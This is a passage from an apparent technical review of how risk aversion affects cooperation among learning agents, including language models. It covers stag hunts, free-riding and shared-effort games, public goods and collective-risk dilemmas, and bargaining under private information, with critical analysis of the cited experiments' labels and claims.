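In the main experiment, agents played a repeated stag hunt for 3,000 episodes, learning through PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with and without the trust factor. With β at 1, which damps the updates after hunting, agents learned to hunt almost all the time. With β at −1, which amplifies those updates, they switched to foraging and ended up hunting about 10% of the time. Agents trained with ordinary PPO ended up hunting about 63% of the time. Adding random noise to the rewards made little difference.

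In the theory, a positive β means risk aversion, but in this experiment Ganguly and colleagues call agents with β = 1 risk-seeking and agents with β = −1 risk-averse. Neither label fits well, because the trust factor changes the size of the updates but not the objective. The result is therefore evidence about damping, though someone who read only the labels could easily take it as evidence that risk-averse objectives prevent cooperation.

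The test also involved only one learning agent. Its partner played randomly, with a probability of hunting redrawn at every step from a distribution that favours neither action, so it hunted about half the time regardless of what the agent did. Against such a partner, always hunting maximises average reward only if the threshold is below 0.5. The high hunting rates show that the damped agent kept choosing to hunt, but there was no mutual cooperation for it to preserve. The large effect is also surprising for such a small intervention, since the trust factor stays between 0.8 and 1.33 across the two settings.

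In the workshop version of the paper, Ganguly and colleagues test risk-averse returns more directly in a separate set of runs. They compare risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking objectives as the partner becomes noisier, this time with positive β meaning risk-averse. At 40% noise, the risk-averse agents hunted only about half the time, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%. This agrees with the proposition, under which a noisy partner can be reliable enough for a risk-neutral agent but not for a risk-averse one. However, the risk-neutral result fits poorly with the paper's other claim, that risk-neutral learners stop cooperating under heavy noise.

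### A stag hunt on a grid

Gonzales and colleagues tested risk aversion in a game where agents have to travel before they can cooperate. Two agents move around a 9×9 grid for 75 steps. Stags are in the corners, and hares are close to where the agents start. An agent picks up whatever prey it walks over and can swap it later. When both agents are carrying prey and are next to each other, and at least one chooses to interact, they collect their payoffs and return to the start. Each gets 4 if both carry stags and 2 if both carry hares. If one carries a stag and the other a hare, the agent with the stag gets 0 and the agent with the hare gets 2.

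The risk-neutral threshold for these payoffs is exactly 0.5, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, although the paper describes joint hare as risk-dominant. Even slight risk aversion therefore favours hare. An entropic level of 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.73, and a level of 1 raises it to 0.88.

After 5,000 training episodes, the less averse pairs earned team returns of nearly 60 per episode, mostly by bringing stags, while the more averse pairs settled on hares and earned about 20. A stag meeting is worth 8 to the team and a hare meeting is worth 4, so those returns correspond to about seven or eight stag meetings per episode and about five hare meetings. The choice of prey accounts for a factor of two in this roughly threefold gap. The more averse pairs also seem to have completed fewer meetings, even though hares are closer.

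The meaning of the risk parameter τ changes within the paper. In the formula for entropic risk, a higher τ means more aversion, but in the experiments, Gonzales and colleagues describe the agents with the lowest τ as the most averse. Those agents, with τ at 0.05 or below, settled on hares, while agents with τ at 0.5 or above hunted stags. If the formula's convention applied to the experiments, the finding would instead be that the most averse agents cooperated best.

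The experimental labels are almost certainly correct. Gonzales and colleagues also trained a risk-neutral version of the algorithm, and it learned to hunt stags. If a τ of 0.005 meant almost no risk aversion, agents trained with that value should have behaved similarly, but they hunted hares.

The risk-neutral agents, however, earned lower returns than the less averse pairs and higher returns than the more averse pairs, so a little risk aversion did no visible harm in this game. This is hard to explain with the threshold alone, because the threshold rises steadily with aversion.

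The algorithm also calculates both agents' policies together at each step, using estimates of both agents' payoffs, so the agents were not independent learners. It looks for an equilibrium in which each agent is risk-averse and somewhat random in its choices, a combination meant to leave only one solution. Risk aversion moves that solution from stag towards hare, whereas in the running game it shrinks the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. The experiment therefore supports the idea that risk aversion favours the safe outcome, but it doesn't measure how often two independent learners would reach it.

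Greater risk aversion did make returns steadier. Gonzales and colleagues added noise to trained pairs' play by making one partner repeat a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, on a random share of steps. The more risk-averse agents kept most of their return at every noise level, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. But this comparison measures each pair against its own return without noise, so a pair that falls from 60 to 20 looks worse than one that stays at 20, even though both end with the same return.

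## When risk aversion makes agents cooperate more

Hunting stag succeeds only if the partner joins in, so risk-averse agents avoid it. In other games, the riskier choice is to leave the work to somebody else. An agent that does so saves effort but loses out if its partner also does nothing, so a risk-averse agent is more likely to do the work itself.

In both cases, risk aversion favours the action whose payoff depends less on what the others do. It therefore reduces cooperation when cooperating is the riskier choice, and increases it when relying on others instead is riskier.

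Suppose two actions have the same average payoff, given what an agent believes about its partner, and a cooperative partner raises the payoff from both but raises one by less. The action that gains less has a higher worst-case payoff and a lower best-case payoff, so a risk-averse agent prefers it. In a stag hunt as Peysakhovich and Lerer define it, the partner's choice always affects a hunter's payoff more than a forager's, so risk aversion never lowers the cooperation threshold.

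Risk aversion can lower the threshold in coordination games outside that definition. Suppose hunting pays 4 with a partner and 2 alone, while foraging pays 3 if both forage and 0 if the partner hunts. Foraging is then the riskier choice. The threshold is 0.20 for a risk-neutral agent and 0.08 for an agent with an entropic risk-aversion level of 1.

The rule can fail if a cooperative partner raises one action's payoff and lowers the other's. For example, one action might yield 10 with a cooperative partner and 3 with an uncooperative one, while the other yields 2 with a cooperative partner and 5 with an uncooperative one. The first action's payoff varies more, but an agent that considers only the worst case still picks the first action, because its lowest payoff is 3 and the other's is 2.

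### When one contributor is enough

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game about free-riding. Two agents each get 1 if at least one of them contributes, and an agent that contributes loses 0.4. A contributor therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while a free-rider gets 1 if its partner contributes and 0 if not.

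A risk-neutral agent free-rides if its partner contributes more than 60% of the time. Under entropic risk with level τ, the partner has to be more reliable than that:

reliability needed to free-ride = (1 − e^(−0.6τ)) / (1 − e^(−τ)).

One change to the game reverses the effect. Suppose the agents get the reward only if both contribute. A contributor now ends up with 0.6 or −0.4, and an agent that stays out gets 0 for certain. This is a stag hunt, and the same increase in risk aversion makes agents less willing to contribute:

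| Entropic level | One contributor is enough: reliability needed to free-ride | Both must contribute: reliability needed to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

More contribution can lower the agents' total payoff, though. In the original game, the two agents get 1.6 in total if exactly one contributes, 1.2 if both do and nothing if neither does, so the socially desirable outcome is for one agent to free-ride on the other. Risk aversion protects the agents from ending up with nothing, but leads to some duplicated effort.

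### Why the prisoner's dilemma doesn't change

Risk aversion can't produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so an agent has no risk to avoid by cooperating.

*Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025) includes in its definition of a risk measure the condition that an option can't count as riskier than another if it never pays less. Entropic risk and CVaR both meet this condition, but subtracting standard deviations from the average payoff does not. In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 otherwise, cooperating pays 3 or 0, and the partner cooperates half the time. An agent that subtracts four standard deviations values defecting at −5 and cooperating at −4.5. It would cooperate, but only because the measure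 penalises the chance of an unusually good result.

Risk aversion has no effect on the one-shot game, but it makes cooperation harder in Skyrms's repeated version, which is a stag hunt. There, an entropic level of 1 raises the cooperation threshold from two thirds to 97%, if the expected totals count as the payoffs.

### The imagined adversary

Mazumdar and colleagues model an agent's caution about other agents as a contest with an imagined adversary. The adversary can change the partner's behaviour to hurt the agent, but pays more the further it moves from what the partner really does. Qu and colleagues, who call this strategic risk aversion, set the price with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

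value of a policy = lowest possible (average payoff against the altered partner + KL divergence / τ).

This gives the same values as entropic risk. A higher τ makes the adversary's changes cheaper, so the agent prepares for worse behaviour.

Suppose an agent in the one-contributor game considers free-riding on a partner who contributes 80% of the time. At a risk-aversion level of 1, the adversary cuts that to about 60%. Free-riding is then worth 0.70, including the adversary's penalty, which still beats the 0.6 from contributing. At a level of 5, the adversary cuts the partner's contributions to about 3%, and free-riding is worth only 0.32. The adversary can't lower the 0.6 from contributing, because that payoff doesn't depend on the partner.

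The agents in this model also make mistakes. They choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a noise level ε sets how often they err. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can improve its objective, which includes both the adversary and the noise, by changing only its own policy. With neither risk aversion nor noise, it becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

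The main appeal of this equilibrium is that agents can find it. Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, even with two players. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that standard learning methods can find the risk-averse equilibrium in any matrix game if the agents are risk-averse and noisy enough. For two agents and some common penalties, the product of both agents' noise levels and risk-aversion levels must be at least 1. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) lowers this requirement to just above one sixteenth for certain penalties and proves that the equilibrium is then unique.

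Neither condition depends on the payoffs, so both cover stag hunts. But a unique equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one. In a stag hunt with sufficiently cautious agents, the unique equilibrium is close to joint foraging.

Mazumdar and colleagues also compare the equilibrium with how people played 13 laboratory games. For each game, they find levels of caution and noise that reproduce average play to within 1%. Because they choose these levels to fit the data, the match shows that the model is flexible enough to describe how people played, which is easier than predicting how they will play.

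### Two theorems about shared effort

Qu and colleagues prove that this kind of risk aversion can increase effort in one class of games and make it more equal among agents in another. In both classes, agents share a reward, but each alone bears the burden of its own effort.

In the paper's first class of games, each agent chooses how much effort to make, and the shared reward is a quadratic function of total effort with a single peak. Each agent's cost grows with the square of its own effort. The theorem is that the average shared reward at equilibrium always rises with risk aversion, up to a limit beyond which the adversary could do unlimited damage.

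Their example has two robots pushing an object towards a target one unit away. Each loses half the square of the remaining distance, plus half the square of its own force. At equilibrium, each robot pushes with an average force of

1 / (3 − τε/2), for τε below 2.

Risk-neutral robots each push with a force of one third, so together they cover two thirds of the distance. Each would do better if the other pushed harder. More risk-averse robots push harder, because a robot that leaves a larger gap depends more on its partner to close it.

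Leaving aside a fixed loss from the noise, each robot's average payoff rises from −0.111 to −0.100 when τε is 1, which is the highest payoff two equal robots can achieve. When τε exceeds about 1.7, they are worse off than risk-neutral robots, even though they keep getting closer to the target. The theorem guarantees a higher shared reward, but not a higher payoff after the agents' effort is subtracted.

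The other theorem covers two agents with a finite set of actions, the same costs and a symmetric reward. Qu and colleagues measure free-riding as the difference between the two agents' average costs. They prove that, for any threshold above zero, enough risk aversion rules out every equilibrium in which the difference exceeds that threshold.

The proof sets the penalty for the adversary's changes close to zero, so each agent plays nearly the policy that does best against the worst possible partner. Because the game is symmetric, this policy is the same for both agents, so their losses are nearly the same too.

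The proof doesn't require that policy to involve much effort. The theorem also applies to the version of the game where both agents must contribute. In that version, at the noise level of 0.2 from Qu and colleagues' example, extremely cautious agents would each contribute only about 12% of the time. Free-riding would disappear because both agents would have almost stopped working.

The theorem also depends on noise. If a partner is certain to contribute, the adversary would incur an infinite penalty for changing the partner's behaviour, so free-riding is safe. Without noise, one agent contributing while the other free-rides therefore remains an equilibrium at every finite level of risk aversion.

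The theorem's guarantee is also very loose for the one-contributor game. It rules nothing out until the risk-aversion level passes 77, whereas solving for the equilibria directly shows that the free-riding ones disappear at a level between 0.8 and 0.9.

In this game's risk-neutral free-riding equilibrium, one agent contributes 88% of the time and the other 20%, for a combined payoff of 1.38. At a risk-aversion level of 5, both contribute about 73% of the time and get a combined 1.27. The free-riding pair does better, but only while its members stay together. If agents from many such pairs meet at random, two free-riders sometimes meet and get only 0.55 between them. The average over all meetings is 1.14, less than the 1.27 that risk-averse agents get with any risk-averse partner.

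### Training with an adversary

Qu and colleagues' algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), implements each agent's imagined adversary as a network. During training, the agent plays with this adversary instead of its partner. The agent learns to raise its return using PPO, the policy-gradient method used in the earlier stag hunt runs. The adversary learns to lower that return while staying close to the real partner's current policy, so the range of behaviour the agent must prepare for shifts as the partner learns.

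They prove that a simplified version of SRPO converges in two-agent matrix games, but only under restrictive conditions. If both agents have the same range of payoffs, the noise level must be more than twice that range. An agent choosing between two actions would then pick the better one at most 61% of the time. The evidence for SRPO in larger tasks therefore comes from experiments.

The experiments compare SRPO with independent PPO, in which agents train directly with one another. The main test is cross-play, where an agent is paired with partners it did not train with.

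The clearest results come from a cooking game on a 5×5 grid. Both agents get 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one to the pot. Each loses 0.2 for every move it makes and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs of independent PPO, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work. These agents often did badly in cross-play, especially when two free-riders were paired.

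With SRPO, both agents worked. They earned more than the independent learners, and their returns hardly changed with new partners. A second worker can add deliveries in this game, unlike in the one-contributor game, so sharing the work doesn't have to lower the total. Free-riding persisted at low levels of risk aversion and disappeared at higher ones. Adding noise without risk aversion did not stop it. Neither did fictitious co-play, which trains an agent against a pool of previously trained partners. The partners in the pool had mostly learned similar policies, and the new agent learned to free-ride on them.

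In a game of tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner. SRPO agents did slightly worse than independent learners with their training partners, but their reward fell much less with new partners or a new runner. Qu and colleagues describe some of the independent learners as free-riding here too. However, the chasers have no private costs, so the paper's theorem can't explain the difference. Zhang and Mazumdar also tested risk-averse chasers against a fixed runner, with five runs per method. Risk-averse and risk-neutral training ended with similar rewards, but the risk-averse runs were more consistent.

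Qu and colleagues also trained warehouse robots in teams of four and tested them in larger teams. With ten robots, independent learners collided more and delivered less, while SRPO robots did better. In the original teams of four, the two methods performed equally well. SRPO also reduced the loss from changing partners in a small version of the card game Hanabi, but the risk-aversion level there was only 0.01, compared with 10 in the cooking game and 20 in the warehouse.

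In the last experiment, Qu and colleagues paired separately trained language models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Each model answered a school mathematics problem from the GSM8K benchmark on its own, then revised its answer over two more rounds after seeing the other's work. A problem counted as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. SRPO raised this joint accuracy in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%, and the other five were below 4.3 points.

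When only one model started with the right answer, SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. This fits the rule, since accepting a partner's answer is a gamble on the partner. When paired with an untrained Llama model, SRPO models also scored 1.7 to 8.5 points higher. But each result comes from a single training run per model and method. The reported confidence intervals cover only variation across repeated tests, so they can't show whether another training run would give the same gain.

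None of these tasks is a stag hunt, because one agent can deliver an onion, catch the runner, deliver goods or solve a problem alone. The experiments are good evidence that risk aversion helps when agents might rely too much on their partners. They don't test whether SRPO would help agents whose effort is wasted unless a partner joins in, and the rule predicts that SRPO would make those agents more likely to give up.

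### A grid world where defecting is the gamble

Zhang and Mazumdar's cooperation game also has a cautious way to cooperate. Two agents start in one corner of a 5×5 grid. Another corner is a cooperation zone, and each agent has its own defection zone in one of the remaining two. An agent that enters its defection zone has to stay there. The rewards at each step are:

| | Partner in cooperation zone | Partner elsewhere, not defecting | Partner in defection zone |
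|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating against a cooperator but nothing against a defector, so the game is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Rewards range from 0.5 to 2 for cooperating and from 0 to 3 for defecting. Risk aversion should favour cooperation because its reward varies less.

If each agent chooses just once between cooperating and defecting, a risk-neutral agent prefers to defect if its partner cooperates more than a third of the time. At an entropic level of 1, an agent prefers to defect only if its partner cooperates more than 82% of the time, and at 5, the level in the experiment, more than 99.99%. Here, the cautious choice also leads to the socially desirable outcome, because two cooperators get 4 per step in total, a cooperator and a defector get 3.5, and two defectors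 get nothing.

Zhang and Mazumdar trained ten pairs of agents with risk aversion and ten without. The risk-averse pairs learned faster and their rewards varied much less, while some of the risk-neutral runs may never have settled. In their explanation, the risk-neutral game has two equilibria, each with a different agent defecting, while a risk-averse agent avoids defecting because its partner might defect too. They give reward curves but no summary figures for how often the agents cooperated, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

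They also prove that their learning algorithm converges under certain conditions on the agents' caution and noise, without assuming anything about the structure of the rewards. The proof doesn't cover the combination of penalties used in the grid experiment, so the stability observed there is an experimental finding.

Another of their games shows that equilibrium effects can hide the rule. An inspectee gets 3 for complying, 5 for cheating without an audit and 0 for cheating with one. If the inspectee cheats, the inspector gets −3 for auditing and −5 for not auditing; if the inspectee complies, the inspector gets 0 for auditing and 3 for not auditing. Zhang and Mazumdar find that when both players become more risk-averse, the inspectee complies more and the inspector audits less, even though the inspector's payoff varies less with auditing than without it.

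A risk-averse inspectee needs less deterrence. Without noise, a risk-neutral inspectee is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspector audits 40% of the time. At an entropic level of 1, an audit rate of about 4% is enough to make the inspectee indifferent. For any given chance of cheating, risk aversion makes auditing more attractive to the inspector, but the inspectee cheats so rarely that the inspector has much less reason to audit.

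## Risk attitudes in public goods and collective-risk games

In a linear public goods game where the agents know the multiplication factor f, risk aversion should not affect whether they contribute, because the difference in payoff between contributing and keeping their coins doesn't depend on what the others do. But in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan and colleagues report that agents they describe as risk-averse kept their coins even when contributing always paid more. This result comes from how they model risk aversion.

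### A power applied to the shared return

They split each agent's payoff into a collective part, its share of the pot, and an individual part, the coins it kept. The agent then maximises

utility = (expected collective return)^β + expected individual return.

When β = 1, this is the ordinary average payoff. Orzan and colleagues call agents with β below 1 risk-averse and agents with β above 1 risk-seeking. They apply the exponent only to the collective part because they see that part as the result of a risky investment, which depends on f and on the other agents.

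Suppose two agents have 4 coins each and f is 2.5:

| | Both contribute | Agent keeps, partner contributes | Agent contributes alone | Both keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Utility, β = 0.5 | 3.16 | 6.24 | 2.24 | 4.00 |
| Utility, β = 2 | 100 | 29 | 25 | 4 |

Whatever the partner does, contributing yields one more coin, yet an agent with β = 0.5 prefers to keep. The equilibria for β below 1 are close to, but not exactly, mutual keeping. The square root rises steeply near zero, so if nobody contributes, an agent gains by contributing very occasionally. In this game, the two agents' probabilities of contributing add up to about 8% at equilibrium.

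Large exponents have the opposite effect. When f = 1.5, an agent with β = 2 contributes even though this always costs it a coin. When f = 0.5 and β = 3, an agent prefers to contribute only if its partner contributes more than about 60% of the time, so the exponent turns the game into a stag hunt. But contributing leaves the pair worse off in this case, because they end up with 2 coins each if both contribute and 4 each if both keep their coins.

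The paper also calculates the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. Calculated with the transformed utilities, this ratio is 1 for β below 0.5, meaning that the agents lose no welfare by keeping their coins. In coins, however, two agents who keep at an f of 2.5 get 4 each when they could have had 10.

### What the trained agents did

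Orzan and colleagues trained 20 independent learners, each with a small neural network that estimated the collective and individual returns separately. In each iteration, they drew f at random between 0.5 and 6.5 and picked four agents to play ten rounds with 4 coins each. They ran every condition 20 times, with and without noise in the agents' readings of f.

Without noise, agents with β at 1 contributed when f was above 4, kept their coins when f was below 1, and did some of each in between. With β at 0.5, agents kept their coins much more often in every game, including those where contributing is the dominant choice. With β at 2 or more, contributions rose sharply in every game, although agents with β at 2 never settled on either action when f was 0.5.

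That last result differs from the two-agent analysis, where an agent with β at 2 never contributes when f is 0.5. Here the returns from ten rounds are added up before being squared, so the same β has a stronger effect in a longer game. In a group of four, an agent that contributes throughout gives each member 5 coins in total, while keeping its coins yields 40. If nobody else contributes, its contributions are worth 5², or 25, to itself, which is less than 40, so it keeps. If one other agent contributes, they are worth 10² − 5², or 75, so it contributes. Universal keeping and universal contribution are therefore both equilibria.

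In mixed populations, each agent drew β from a normal distribution centred on 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and no noise, cooperation broke down at both f = 3.5 and f = 6.5. At f = 6.5, an agent with β below about 0.92 prefers keeping to contributing over ten rounds, even if the other three always contribute, and 44% of draws fall below that value.

Wider spreads raised contributions in every game. Half the draws are below 1 at any spread, but the share above 2 grows from 2% at a standard deviation of 0.5 to 31% at 2 and 37% at 3. The same share falls below zero, where the formula makes a larger shared return undesirable. These runs are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary differences in caution affect contributions.

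### Why this is not a test of risk aversion

Because the exponent applies to the expected return, variance has no effect. An agent with β = 0.5 is indifferent between a certain collective return of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20. The exponent does change the value of shared coins relative to kept ones. For this agent, ten shared coins count for as much as 3.16 kept ones.

That exchange rate also depends on the unit of account. If the agents in the table counted their coins in hundreds, contributing alongside a contributor would be worth √0.10, or about 0.32, and keeping would be worth √0.05 + 0.04, or about 0.26. The supposedly risk-averse agent would now contribute. A risk attitude can't reverse a choice between two certain amounts of the same currency.

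The experiment therefore seems to show what happens when agents discount collective reward. The noise condition is consistent with this, since agents with β at 0.5 behaved much the same whether or not they knew f exactly, though they already cooperated so little that noise could hardly have reduced their cooperation further.

A proper test would apply the risk measure to each episode's total payoff before averaging, so that a shared coin and a kept coin count equally. Risk-averse agents should then play like risk-neutral ones when f is known, which makes that case a useful control, and contribute less when f is uncertain. Suppose two agents know only that f is equally likely to be 1 or 3.5. An agent that contributes alone gets 2 or 7 coins, an average of 4.5, while one that keeps its coins is certain to have 4. A risk-neutral agent therefore contributes, but an agent with an entropic risk-aversion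 level of 1 values contributing at 2.7 coins and keeps its coins.

Another kind of caution concerns partners. Qu and colleagues penalise variation in what partners do, which made agents work harder in their shared-effort games.

### When failing to cooperate is the risk

In a collective-risk dilemma, group members contribute towards a target and may lose some or all of what they have left if they miss it. Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 to model efforts to prevent dangerous climate change. Cautious agents have a reason to cooperate in this game because contributing has a certain cost but missing the target exposes everyone to a large loss.

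Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives*, trained 200 agents on a collective-risk game. At each step, six random agents decide whether to contribute 10% of their wealth. If at least three do, everyone keeps their remaining wealth. Otherwise, each agent faces a set risk of losing 70% of it. The agents are risk-averse because they value each outcome by the logarithm of their wealth before averaging.

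Risk aversion makes cooperation more attractive in collective-risk games. For a risk-neutral group, everyone contributing is better than everyone keeping their endowment only if the risk of loss is above 14%. With logarithmic utility, which is risk-averse, the threshold is 9%, according to a condition derived by Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*.

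Whether an agent gains by contributing also depends on how likely its contribution is to decide the outcome. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a risk-neutral agent that could lose everything gains by contributing when the risk multiplied by its chance of being pivotal exceeds the share of its wealth that it contributes. In Merhej and colleagues' game, an agent is pivotal if exactly two of the other five contribute. At a risk of 50%, a risk-neutral agent gains by contributing if each of the others contributes with a probability between 21% and 55%. With logarithmic utility, the range is 18% to 66%. Below the range, the group will probably fail even if the agent contributes, and above it the others will probably succeed without the agent.

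Risk aversion thus widens the range at both ends, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If nobody else contributes, one agent can't reach the target alone and does best to keep its wealth. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* finds that universal free-riding can also still arise when risk, cost and cooperation affect one another.

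### Groups whose members face different risks

Merhej and colleagues' agents learned to contribute about 60% of the time when each faced a 50% risk of loss if its group missed the target, and groups reached the target 80% of the time. The researchers then raised the risk for half the population and lowered it by the same amount for the other half. In the extreme case, half were certain to suffer the loss if their group failed and the other half faced no risk. The safe agents stopped contributing, the exposed agents contributed 58% of the time, and the success rate fell to 27%. These figures come from five runs per setting.

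The safe agents' choice is easy to understand, but the exposed agents had good reason to contribute more. At those rates, a contribution lowers an exposed agent's logarithmic utility by 0.11 but prevents an average loss of about 0.36. Merhej and colleagues also find that the exposed agents should contribute more if all agents in the same risk class act together.

The learning rule explains the shortfall. Each agent keeps a score for each action, adds the payoff whenever it uses that action, and lets old scores fade slowly. Every payoff in this game is zero or negative, so using an action can only lower its score. The better action loses less per use, but its losses add up as the agent uses it more often. Learning settles where the accumulated losses from the two actions are nearly equal, which for the exposed agents is at a contribution rate of about 57%.

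If the exposed agents always contributed, groups would succeed about 66% of the time. If all agents faced equal risks and contributed up to the 66% rate at which contributing stops being worthwhile, groups would succeed about 89% of the time. Unequal risks would still reduce success among agents that learn better, but by much less than the fall from 80% to 27%.

Merhej and colleagues state that, given how the others had learned to play, not contributing was always an agent's most profitable choice. Under their payoffs, this is false for the population with equal 50% risks. When the others contribute 60% of the time, an agent is pivotal in 23% of groups, and contributing saves it 0.14 in logarithmic utility but loses it only 0.11. The statement would be correct for a risk-neutral agent.

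Payments between the two halves solved the problem in the extreme case. Whenever a group reached the target, each exposed agent paid 20% of its initial wealth into a fund for the safe agents who had contributed. The safe agents then always contributed, and the success rate rose to 96%. Exposed agents ended with 72% of their initial wealth instead of 49%, and safe agents with 109% instead of 100%.

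Agents can also differ in their estimates of the risk. In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) give all agents the same true risk but make half overestimate it and half underestimate it. At a true risk of 10%, agents who learned as if it were 20% contributed about 45% of the time, and agents who learned as if it were zero contributed 3%. The balance of accumulated losses predicts both figures. Because the two kinds of agent were in the same groups, their success rates differed by only about ten percentage points.

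At a risk of 30%, the success rate also fell with group size, from 85% in pairs to around 40% in groups of 20. When a fifth of the agents held half the wealth, it stayed near 50% at every size, so inequality hurt small groups and helped the largest ones.

### Language models in the same games

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that separates risk aversion from a habit of contributing. Six copies of a language model start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a set probability. A risk-neutral group does best by contributing nothing when that probability is below 50% and 20 units each when it is above 50%.

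Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level. In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain the models' behaviour at low risk. At 10% risk, an agent must choose between a certain 20 units and a 90% chance of 40, and one with logarithmic utility takes the certain 20.

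But four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Luna, also contributed when the risk was zero, which no attitude to risk can explain. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at 10% risk, which is consistent with strong risk aversion. Under the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 8 units at 10% risk and 20 at 90%, so it responded to the size of the risk.

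Caution can also emerge without a risk-averse objective. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained in teams by reinforcement learning, with every copy rewarded for the team's result. In a public goods game that was not among its training tasks, contributions reached 81% of the endowment after 100 training steps, fell to 31% after 150, and recovered to about 50% after 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout.

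In a stag hunt where at least six of eight agents had to hunt, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. The share of agents who mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their written reasoning rose from 84% to nearly 100%, while openly self-interested language did not increase. Mentioning safety can't by itself explain the change, since 84% already did so when almost all agents hunted. By the end, foraging for the guaranteed payoff may have been the better choice, because if each agent hunts independently 56% of the time, a hunter has the five partners it needs only about a third of the time.

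## How private information blocks agreement, and how it combines with risk aversion

Two risk-neutral agents can fail to make a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a seller owns an item that is worth nothing to it, and a buyer values the item at some amount between 0 and 1. The buyer knows this amount, but the seller knows only that every amount in the range is equally likely. The seller names one take-it-or-leave-it price.

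The buyer accepts a price p if its value is above p, which happens with probability 1 − p. The seller's average income is therefore p(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 1/2. Half of all buyers refuse that price, although nearly all of them would gain from some lower price that the seller would also prefer to no sale. The failed sales are the less valuable ones, so they account for only a quarter of the possible gains. Trade creates 3/8 on average out of a possible 1/2, with 1/4 going to the seller and 1/8 to the buyer.

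The seller could ask the buyer what the item is worth to it, but a buyer that expects to pay what it reports will report a low value. The seller can deter low reports only by refusing to sell to buyers that make them. A firm price of 1/2 does this. It turns away buyers that value the item at less than 1/2, which lets the seller charge the others more.

The loss arises because one side knows the value and the other doesn't. If neither side knew it, the buyer would pay up to the average of 1/2, the seller would ask slightly less, and every sale would go through. The loss also depends on who sets the price. If the informed buyer made the offer, it would propose a price just above 0, and the seller would accept.

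### When the secret is about quality

In that sale, the buyer's private information affects only the buyer's own gain. More trade can fail if one side's private information determines what the other side will get. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) gives an example with used cars whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But only the owners know each car's quality.

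At a price of p, owners offer only the cars with quality below p. The average quality on offer is p/2, which buyers value at 3p/4. This is less than p, so no car sells at any price. For example, at a price of 2, all the cars are on offer and their average quality is 1, so buyers will pay at most 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.75, and buyers will pay at most 1.125. Each price cut leads the owners of the best remaining cars to withdraw.

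The owner of a good car can't stop this by describing it honestly, because the owner of a bad car would give the same description. If nobody knew any car's quality, owners would value each car at 1 and buyers at 1.5, so all the owners would sell. Akerlof counts the loss of this average gain of 1/2 per car as the cost of dishonesty in this market. With qualities spread this way, trade survives only if buyers value cars at least twice as much as owners do.

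Akerlof thought the same process explained why older Americans had trouble buying medical insurance. As premiums rise, the people who still want cover are increasingly those who expect to need it. He cites a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The figures fit his explanation, but they don't rule out others, such as retired people losing cover that came with a job.

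### When both sides have secrets

Letting the informed side make the offer solves the first sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no such solution exists if both sides have secrets. Their theorem is about one seller, one buyer and one item, under these conditions:

- The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each trader knows only its own.
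- Each amount could lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both traders are risk-neutral.
- Either trader can refuse to take part once it knows its own cost or value.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, even if the procedure includes messages, mediators or many rounds of offers. The proof covers all procedures by using the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both traders how much they value the item and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, which an equilibrium rules out. Showing that no procedure based on honest reports can be fully efficient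 is therefore enough.

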